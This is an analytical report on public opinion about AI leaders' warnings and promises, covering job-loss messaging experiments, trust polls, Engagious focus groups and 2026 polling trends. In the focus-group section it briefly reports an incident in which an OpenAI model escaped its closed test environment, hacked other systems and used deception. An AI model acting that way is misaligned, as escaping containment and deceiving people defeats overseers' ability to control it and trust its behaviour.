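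Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one because the distant date may have seemed more credible, though they did not measure credibility. If they are right, people had little reason to demand retraining now, because they doubted the 2026 forecast and the job losses they did expect were far off. The difference may also be due to chance, because a significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 do not prove that the two dates had different effects.

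The texts may have been too short. Participants in Battiston's experiment read three paragraphs and had to show that they had understood them. Their policy views changed, but the effect had largely or entirely disappeared two months later. A few paragraphs are a small part of what people know about taxes, welfare and their preferred party.

Another explanation is that worried people dislike the proposed remedies. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) reported doubts about basic income in a survey of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries. Someone who fears losing a job may want to keep it, and may see accepting a monthly payment as admitting defeat. This explanation fits Battiston's results best, since the warning increased general demand for action much more clearly than support for any particular remedy.

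### Promises of higher productivity

Of the statements tested in these experiments, the optimistic politician's is the closest to an abundance claim. It reduced demand for intervention and willingness to sign a petition, mainly the pessimistic petition. An executive who wants less regulation might welcome both effects, but they were small, and P values of 0.033 and 0.017 are not strong evidence when so many outcomes were measured.

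A newer experiment tested managers, who help decide whether AI replaces workers. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) gave 2,000 American and British managers different information about AI. Learning that AI displaces workers reduced the managers' intended use of AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations and their hiring and staffing plans by 0.2. If intended AI use followed a bell curve, the average manager who read about displacement would rank at about the 31st to 34th percentile of those who had not. Information about AI's productivity benefits had no effect on average.

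The managers reacted in the opposite way from Japanese employees, who became more willing to use AI when they expected it to replace more jobs. One possible explanation is that employees may want to learn a tool that could replace them, while managers may hesitate to introduce one that could replace members of their team. However, the countries and texts also differed.

In a poll reported by Gizmodo, the message that AI "will create economic productivity that benefits everyone" had a net trust rating of −20, and the message that AI will not cause widespread job losses had a rating of −41. Many Americans may accept that AI will raise productivity but doubt that they will benefit. In a December 2025 survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), 64% said things in America are rigged for the elite.

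None of these messages offered people a high income without work, and neither did the milder promises in Bingaman's experiment, so the experiments do not test Musk's promise of universal high income.

### From anonymous forecasts to Amodei's warning

Amodei warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. Menon and Zhang's forecasts for 2026 and 2030, about two and six years ahead at the time, come closest to his timeframe. Neither significantly raised worry about job loss. If his warning had the same effect, reading it once would do little to increase support for retraining or basic income.

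But people may react differently to Amodei, a named person who sells the technology, than to anonymous experts. Engagious (2026) tested a message that named him, Musk and Altman, but it was about catastrophic risks, not jobs. Amodei also singled out entry-level office workers in his warning. Aoki's sample included young employees but excluded students and unemployed graduates, who have the most reason to worry about entry-level jobs. And people who follow the news saw his warning repeatedly, whereas participants in the experiments read one text once.

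Public opinion has also had time to change since 2024. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and job loss was their most common fear about AI, shared by 64%. Hartley and colleagues found that the average American worker now sees a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. To that worker, Amodei's unemployment range may seem to confirm what they already expect. Since 2025, companies including Amazon and Microsoft have cited AI as a reason for large layoffs, which could make a short deadline more believable than it was in March 2024.

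Newer experiments may show whether these changes matter. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a paper presented at an April 2026 conference, examines how learning their own job's risk of automation affects people's anxiety and policy views. The AEA RCT Registry lists another experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which Cornell University's research office approved in June, with 1,500 planned participants. Its main groups will have 250 people each. Comparing two of them on an evenly split question gives a margin of error of almost 9 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a policy effect as large as the one Battiston and colleagues found.

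## Whether the public believes the people who run AI companies

Focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in summer 2026 come closest to testing whether people believe AI leaders.

### Focus groups on executives' warnings

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage.

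The July script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that build the technology, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the Hugging Face attack, explaining that an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

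The incident may well have been more persuasive than the executives, but Engagious also made other changes between the rounds. It dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't persuaded users because they didn't think it applied to them. It argued instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious also acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have made the August audience more receptive. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and its summary omits the number of participants and their dial scores, so readers can't calculate how large the difference was or how easily chance could have produced it. Focus groups are also small, and one confident speaker can sway the rest.

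The executives' failure to convince conservatives may not have mattered much for policy. In July, participants supported all six measures Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. In August, the measures included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred such specific rules to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

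Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a promise of abundance. Participants disbelieved many of its claims about rapid gains in health, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious wrote the script as the opposition to its own case for safety rules, and described many of the script's arguments as weak. Stronger arguments might have persuaded more people, and participants might have reacted differently if the promise had come from a particular executive.

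It is unclear why conservatives were harder to convince, since they do not simply dislike AI companies more. In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll, which ranks the best-known brands in America, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a 1-point gap in 2024, Axios reported. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. People who think well of a company may find it harder to believe that its product could kill them. *AI's PR is in the toilet*, a conservative column from Blaze Media, offers another explanation, tracing the right's suspicion of technology companies to years of disputes over censorship on social media. It says warnings from Musk and Amodei do make voters uneasy, but compares the situation to Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted". On that account, a warning can make people more afraid of AI without making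 them trust the person who gave it.

Audiences can be divided by more than party. Trippenbach and colleagues used the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey to identify two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", as especially receptive to messages about everyday harms. The first group's name suggests that people can like technology and still respond to a warning about it.

### How few people trust AI leaders

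About three in four American adults distrust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 45% said they had no trust in them and 29% said they had not much trust. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

Many people who distrust AI executives still worry about the danger. In the same poll, 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 74% distrusted the leaders, so at least 47% were both concerned and distrustful. Their concern may come from films, news of incidents or independent scientists, or they may believe executives' warnings while disliking the people who give them.

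Polls rank individual executives in different orders. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports a CNBC/Generation Lab survey that asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted various technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives net ratings (the percentage with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative one) from a May survey of 1,566 registered voters, conducted with the polling firm co/efficient.

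| Executive | Young adults who distrust him on AI | Net rating among registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | 65% | −3 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | about 70% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | about 70% | −66 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | about 76% | −33 |

Amodei is the most distrusted of these four among young adults, but voters rate him well above Altman and Zuckerberg. Age may explain part of the difference, as may how the surveys treated people with no opinion. The young adults' answers about Nadella add up to 100%, which suggests that they had to choose between trust and distrust. Some who had never heard of Amodei might therefore have picked distrust. A net rating counts people with no opinion as zero, which pulls a little-known executive's score towards the middle. The gaps between Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg among young adults are too small to matter, since TechSpot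 reported that 31% trusted Altman, 30% Musk and 29% Zuckerberg.

What people think of an executive can also determine what they think of his product. In Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, which asked Americans to discuss AI in their own words, views of xAI's chatbot Grok depended less on the chatbot than on how people already felt about Musk. People felt strongly both for and against him, so attaching his name to a message might persuade some readers and put off others.

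In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), Amodei called AI's unpopularity "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades. He wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He doubted that any publicity campaign would help, and thought "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might.

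The polls support Amodei's remedy better than his diagnosis. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has declined, and that most Americans have little or none. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of people in Britain view AI companies unfavourably, compared with 50% for large technology companies and 52% for arms manufacturers. But distrust varies across the technology industry. Veleonis found that voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively by an average of 20 points, and viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively by 20 to 42 points. Google and Microsoft also build AI, but people have known them for years as suppliers of useful products.

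Using AI may also improve people's views of AI companies. In the British survey, daily AI users were the only group in which more people viewed the companies favourably (41%) than unfavourably (34%). Among people who had never used AI, 76% viewed them unfavourably. However, people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

All these polls measure something broader than whether people believe a particular statement. CNBC's question, for example, was about acting responsibly. A person might not trust Altman to run a dangerous technology responsibly but still believe him when he says it is dangerous.

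### Trust in companies and support for slowing AI

People who trust AI companies are less likely to want restrictions on them. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 1,099 American adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of May to July 2023. They measured trust with three questions: how much people trusted the companies, whether they thought the makers of language models put safety before profit, and whether they thought an AI's makers could control all its current and future versions. They compared people who were alike in age, politics, trust in government, trust in AI itself and several other traits.

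Each increase of one standard deviation in trust in companies was associated with a drop of 0.27 standard deviations in support for slowing AI development. A standard deviation measures how far answers typically are from the average. For support, it was 1.56 points on a scale from 1 to 7, so the drop was about 0.4 points.

When Bullock and colleagues also compared people who saw equal danger in AI, the fall in support for slowing AI shrank to 0.14 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points. Roughly half of the original link therefore overlaps with perceived risk, since people who trust the companies tend to see less danger. The link between trust in companies and support for banning advanced AI disappeared. By contrast, people who trusted government more tended to be more supportive of both slowing AI and banning its most advanced forms.

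We can't tell from the survey whether trust in the companies reassures people, or whether people who see little danger have no reason to distrust them. Either way, the pattern is awkward for an executive who calls for a slowdown, as Amodei did in September 2026. The people most likely to believe him were the least inclined to want a slowdown in 2023, and many of those who already wanted one had little trust in companies like his. His call might have changed the minds of people who trust Anthropic, but we can't tell that from a 2023 survey.

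### Experiments that vary the messenger

There seems to be no published experiment that puts the same words under the names of an AI executive and an independent scientist.

The largest experiment on a related comparison is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read either a positive text about AI saving energy or a negative one about AI consuming it, from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

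| Text | Change when a scientist delivered it | Change when a news outlet delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Responses depended heavily on what the text said and hardly at all on who delivered it. Brodeur and colleagues found a difference between the messengers on only one outcome, a preference for AI-enabled fridges (P = 0.036). They measured more than a dozen outcomes, so there was about an even chance that at least one would differ this much by luck. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Hafner and others on home heating, in which four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness were equally persuasive.

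The messengers in the AI experiment, scientists and a news outlet, differed far less than executives and scientists do. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so readers of both versions were ultimately relying on scientists. Neither messenger sold AI or would obviously gain from being believed. Readers who ignore the difference between a scientist and a journalist may still care whether a speaker owns billions of dollars' worth of shares in an AI company.

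The negative text also increased pessimism about AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, while the positive text had no clear effect on that belief. If the same were true of executives' statements, a warning about one danger would damage AI's general reputation more than a promise of one benefit would improve it. But Brodeur and colleagues point out that their positive text was about energy use in buildings and their negative one was about AI more generally, so the negative text may have had a wider effect on people's beliefs simply because its subject was broader.

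A Chinese experiment comes closer to comparing executives with scientists. Meijuan Zhang's dataset, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), contains answers that 635 Chinese adults gave in April 2026. Each person spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post was attributed to one of six sources: AI companies, scientists, governments, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. Participants rated their trust in AI before and after reading, and also rated the post's credibility and their fear of AI.

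The dataset's description covers this design but includes no results. With about 106 people for each source, a comparison of companies with scientists would have a margin of error of roughly 0.27 standard deviations, so it could detect a moderate source effect but would probably miss a small one. A company also differs from a famous founder, and Chinese readers may trust companies, scientists and the government differently than Americans do.

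### Are the warnings marketing?

In April 2026, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Amodei had just repeated his concern that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis", soon after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that only a few selected partners could use it. Altman was not a neutral judge, since he competes with Anthropic. He had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and five months after the accusation he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

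The episode fits the theory that warnings advertise a product's power, but Anthropic also gave up revenue from every customer it turned away. People who think Amodei is sincere and people who think he is a salesman would both have predicted the same announcement, so it is not evidence for one view over the other.

A reputation for ethics can attract customers. In Slingshot Strategies' poll, a 79-year-old Democrat from Kansas said she would be more interested in using Claude because of Anthropic's ethics. She was worried about AI in the military and did not mention extinction. Executives' talk of catastrophe has not made AI popular. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about its use, according to Pew figures cited by Axios.

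Investors are a different audience. Anthropic's record flotation shows that the risk warnings in its prospectus did not deter them, but it doesn't show that the warnings attracted them. A company selling shares must legally disclose serious risks, and investors may have bought because revenue was growing. Swoboda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry, attributing the surge in AI investment mainly to ChatGPT's success.

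Support for regulation can worry investors. 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* reports that David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states. Amodei responded with a public statement, which 404 Media thought he had clearly written to calm investors watching the dispute.

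Critics also suspect that executives want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, is evidence against this. The law requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, so it burdens Anthropic and its biggest rivals but not start-ups. A critic could reply that publishing a protocol takes little effort for a company that already has one. Anthropic also opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for 10 years, even though it would have freed the company from laws like SB 53.

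Amodei's proposal to limit the pace of AI progress is harder to judge. If the limits applied only to the most advanced developers, others could catch up, which would hurt Anthropic. If every new developer also had to meet expensive safety standards, the limits could protect Anthropic from competition. His motives may be the same in either case.

Executives' defenders can point out that some of the warnings are older than the companies they supposedly advertise. Musk had no AI lab to promote when he spoke of summoning a demon in 2014, the year before OpenAI's founding and nine years before he founded xAI. He also fell out with Google co-founder Larry Page over AI safety, and 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* lists reporting that traces today's AI industry partly to that quarrel. But this is better evidence of what Musk believed in 2014 than of why he repeats the warning now, because a sincere belief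 can later become useful to a business.

The AI Impacts surveys give another reason to doubt that executives made the danger up, because many researchers who do not run companies put the risk about as high as Musk does. An executive who sincerely fears AI may still choose when to mention the risk, and how dramatically, with his company's interests in mind. How much each motive contributes cannot be determined from the public record.

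### How self-interest can make a warning more convincing

Listeners who suspect a speaker of self-interest usually discount claims that would benefit him. They may give extra weight to a claim that would harm him, because he seems to have no reason to make it unless it is true. How much a statement should change a listener's mind therefore depends on how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. In the language of probability,

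odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance he would say it if true / chance he would say it if false).

Suppose a listener starts out giving the promise of abundance and the warning of catastrophe each a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. These figures are invented.

| What the listener thinks | Chance he would say it if true | Chance he would say it if false | Belief after hearing it |
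|---|---|---|---|
| Promises attract investors | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Warnings drive customers and investors away | 40% | 5% | 67% |
| Warnings advertise a powerful product | 60% | 50% | 23% |

A promise of abundance barely changes a listener's mind, because an executive with shares to sell would probably make it anyway. A warning about AI risk more than triples the listener's estimate of that risk if it appears to hurt the company, but has almost no effect if it looks like advertising. Two people can therefore agree that Amodei is selfish but disagree about whether to believe his warnings, because they disagree about whether frightening the public helps his company.

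In an August 2026 manifesto, Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone". Common Dreams reported that TechCrunch editor Russell Brandom predicted the public would not be receptive, partly because of its experience with social media. His prediction is plausible, but he did not measure the public's reaction.

The same reasoning could explain the split in the July focus groups. Perhaps the liberals saw the executives as admitting something damaging, while the conservatives heard a sales pitch or a bid for political influence. Engagious did not report asking them about this. Motives matter somewhat less for an account of the Hugging Face attack, because listeners can check whether the attack happened without deciding what Amodei wants.

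Actions can also make a warning more credible if they cost a company more than the publicity is worth. Delaying a profitable product for a year would be stronger evidence of fear than an essay, and much stronger than a two-week delay. A listener who thinks the publicity is worth more than the lost sales could still dismiss either delay.

Researchers could test this explanation by asking people whether warnings help or hurt AI companies, then showing each person either a promise or a warning under Amodei's name and telling a random half of each group what his shares are worth. If the explanation is right, learning about the shares should make the promise less believable to nearly everyone. It should make the warning less believable to people who think warnings help AI companies, and more believable to people who think warnings hurt the companies. If it made both messages less believable by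 the same amount in every group, a general distrust of rich executives would be the simpler explanation.

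## What polls show before and after major statements

Americans were already worried about AI well before AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. Repeated polls show whether opinion changed around that call and around the 2023 statement on extinction.

### Public reactions to the 2023 statement

After Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others signed the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with it, and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample, in which 31% disagreed, and sorted their reasons for disagreeing by theme.

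Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason, given by 36% of objectors, was that other problems mattered more. Many of them mentioned climate change or thought it absurd to compare AI with nuclear war. About 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Another 9% said people would stay in control, 9% pointed to AI's benefits, and only 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction. Some objectors were therefore rejecting the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and might still have supported rules on AI.

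The 59% doesn't show that the executives persuaded anyone, because nobody had asked the question before they signed. YouGov (2023) provides a better comparison. On 3 April 2023, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. On 20 November, nearly six months after the statement, it asked 1,989 adults the same question, and 43% were concerned. The margin of error on the difference is at least 2.3 points, so concern may have fallen slightly and almost certainly did not rise much between the two polls. It could have jumped in June and faded by November. The April figure may also have been unusually high, because the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter calling for a pause days earlier.

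### Questions repeated in the same words

Comparable data over many years are rare, as Our World in Data points out, but a few American pollsters have repeated their questions often enough to show a trend.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports answers to the Pew Research Center's yearly question on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac asks about harm and good in people's own daily lives, and the share expecting harm rose 11 points in the year to March 2026 (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). MarketingProfs gives the late 2024 result for YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race, and YouGov (2025) gives two results for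 2025.

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |

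The share of adults in Pew's surveys who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, its only large increase. ChatGPT became widely used and executives signed the CAIS statement in 2023, so the increase cannot be attributed to either alone. The national figure has barely changed since, but between 2023 and 2026 the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

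Expectations of job loss have grown more consistently. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's, and from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 in Quinnipiac's (Quinnipiac University, 2026, trend tables). Amodei warned about entry-level jobs in May 2025, between the two Quinnipiac polls, so the timing fits with him influencing opinion.

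By contrast, a YouGov poll in late June 2025, only a month after Amodei's warning, found that 31% of American workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, down from 48% in August 2024. Over roughly the same period, concern that AI could end the human race rose. If his warning had been the main influence on opinion that summer, we would expect the opposite pattern.

Publication dates can also mislead. In October 2026, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI had entered the top ten of Chapman University's yearly ranking of fears for the first time, with harm to the political process in third place and harm to the economy in seventh. Chapman had collected the answers in the spring, before the September warnings that a reader could easily connect them with. Similarly, in March 2026, Hedrih's *Most Americans don't fear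 an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026) described a study whose 402 participants had answered in June 2023.

Concern about extinction has not made AI a leading political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or 25% of all voters polled, did not name AI as a top-two issue.

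### Who expects to gain from AI

The closest measure of belief in abundance is the share of people who expect AI to benefit them or the economy. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June 2026, 37% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives and 35% a negative one (YouGov, 2026). Only 17% expected a mainly positive effect on the economy, while 41% expected a mainly negative one. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October found a similar gap between personal and wider effects. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports that 50% said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society.

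The figures for the economy better indicate whether people believe Musk's and Altman's promises, because someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can say AI is good for them without expecting an end to scarcity. Even the personal benefits people expect are modest. In the October poll, only 3% called AI "extremely" good for them, and 34% saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. In a May YouGov poll that asked more directly about sharing the gains, just 8% thought it very likely that everyone would benefit from AI, and 64% doubted that the benefits would be widespread, Dataconomy reported.

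Americans have become less optimistic about AI as its leaders have promised more. In Pew's surveys, the share who are more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Musk began to speak of universal high income during this period, and his promises may have slowed the decline but did not reverse it.

The Economist/YouGov poll also asked whether people agreed with lightly edited statements by AI leaders, who were not named. It found that 65% agreed with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI would open up ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today, and 54% agreed with Altman that AI would change jobs as earlier technologies had. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed, with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence. The mildly optimistic statements were much more popular than Yudkowsky's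 prediction. However, the poll included no promise as large as Musk's, and people might have answered differently if they had known who was speaking.

### September 2026 by date

The events of September 2026 offer the best chance so far to look for an effect of executives' warnings, because several pollsters were surveying people within days of those events.

- **Early September:** An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly. Several current and former employees of the company warned that AI could kill everyone, which prompted Amodei to write his essay, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).
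- **12 September:** Amodei called for companies to slow the pace of AI development, and Altman and Musk endorsed the call.
- **13–15 September:** The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico. 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% favoured a pause in development, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).
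- **18 September:** CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.
- **30 September:** Quinnipiac released a poll in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- **8 October:** 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (AP-NORC), which appeared in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

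Public First conducted the Politico poll only after Amodei's essay appeared, so it cannot show what people had thought a week earlier. Some journalists still attributed the result to AI leaders. The summary of *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) said most Americans were "buying" the leaders' warnings.

In the same poll, however, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. This result is compatible with the low trust in AI leaders that Quinnipiac found.

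### How much the wording matters

Politico's 63% combines three answers: 17% said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. That total is 10 points higher than the 53% a Yahoo/YouGov poll reported on the same subject less than a year earlier, in October 2025. Without the "moderate" group, Politico's total is 37%, which is 16 points lower than the Yahoo/YouGov figure. The comparison would be meaningful only if both pollsters had asked the same question and offered the same answers.

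Polls from 2026 alone give very different pictures of how many Americans fear extinction.

| Pollster | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May–June | Agree that superintelligence would kill everyone | 22% |
| The Argument (Jain), May–June | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH), October | "High risk" of extinction | 33% |
| Politico (The Express Tribune), September | Significant risk or almost certain | 37% |
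| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| Politico (The Express Tribune), September | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The three autumn polls agree fairly well on the strongest answers, which between 33% and 38% of people chose. The headline figures are much larger because they include people who chose a middle option. "Somewhat concerned" is especially hard to interpret, since people may choose it because they think extinction is fairly likely or because even a tiny chance of it alarms them.

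Support for a pause depends just as much on the alternatives offered. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, which 47% chose, while 30% wanted to stop until experts could evaluate safety. A year earlier, just under two-thirds had supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven" in a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause. Many people like the idea of a pause but prefer a milder slowdown if a pollster offers it, so these results don't mean that support for a pause fell from about 65% to 30%.

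### Did opinion move in September?

Quinnipiac's question on harm in daily life is the best test in these polls because Quinnipiac asked it in both March and September. The share who expected more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. If the September sample was about as large as March's 1,397 people, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 5 points, so a rise of 2 or 3 points is possible but a large one is unlikely. More people might still have become worried about extinction, since the question covered only daily life.

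Opinion on the speed of AI development also seems to have been stable. In February, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov found 71% in early May and 65% three weeks later, and AP-NORC reported 64% in October. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Without them, its February figure rises to 75%, well above AP-NORC's. The previous winter, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries such as China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

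Concern that AI will end humanity appears to have risen, but only over a longer period and mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, but stayed almost the same among conservatives (45% and 44%). In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of people nationally were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though that wording covers nuclear weapons as well as AI.

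After its poll of 18–21 September, YouGov also reported that concern about AI was rising quickly (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*), so concern may have risen that month on some questions and not on others. Among Democrats, 53% called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

### Why timing does not identify the cause

Even a clear rise in worry in September would not have shown that the executives' statements caused it. OpenAI had published its report on the Hugging Face attack only in August, and Amodei discussed the attack in his essay. Someone who became worried after reading about the essay may have been reacting to the attack itself.

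Data centres gave people other reasons to dislike AI, as did layoffs that companies blamed on it. In March 2026, 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Common Dreams reported that in AP-NORC's polls, the share of Democrats highly worried about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in 2026. AI leaders' warnings about extinction can hardly explain growing concern about water and electricity.

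Politicians were also talking about AI that month. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and on 15 September he headlined a forum in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Trump called the warnings a hoax. When politicians take opposing positions on an issue, their supporters often follow them, which could help explain why concern rose among liberals and not among conservatives. Alternatively, liberals may have found the executives more convincing, as they did in Engagious's focus groups.

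Public opinion can also influence what executives say. Executives read polls, and a company that expects the public to demand regulation has a reason to propose its own version first. Finally, the warnings by Anthropic's staff could have both worried the public and prompted Amodei's essay, in which case public concern would have risen around the time of the essay even if nobody had read it.

### A study that could separate the causes

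Pollsters could have learned more by interviewing a few hundred people every day from August onwards. A sudden change in their answers on 13 September would then have pointed to Amodei's essay more than to data centres, which people had been arguing about for months. But this method works best when events are far apart, and that September a resignation, the essay, several endorsements and a political forum all came within about two weeks.

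Random assignment would give a clearer answer. In a hypothetical study, researchers survey 10,000 people in early September and find that 40% consider AI a serious threat. As soon as Amodei publishes his essay, they pay a random half to read it and the other half to read something unrelated. A month later, the figure is 47% among those who read the essay and 44% in the other group.

Both groups lived through the same layoffs, incidents and speeches, so those events cannot explain the 3-point gap. The margin of error is about 2 points. The second group's 4-point rise reflects everything that happened that month, including any effect of the essay on members who came across it in the news. The gap would therefore measure the effect of extra exposure to the essay, and could understate the essay's full influence.

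To separate the effect of Amodei's warning from that of the attack he described, the researchers would need four groups: one given a plain account of the attack, one given the warning without the attack, one given both, and one given neither. They would have to prepare much of this before anyone knew an essay was coming, which may be why such studies are rare.

### Evidence from other countries

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain on the same three days. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, between 55% and 65% of people in each of these countries and the United States saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 45% and 51% favoured a pause. Americans stood out mainly in the share who thought humanity's destruction almost certain, which was 17%. The six-country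 average was 12%, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five.

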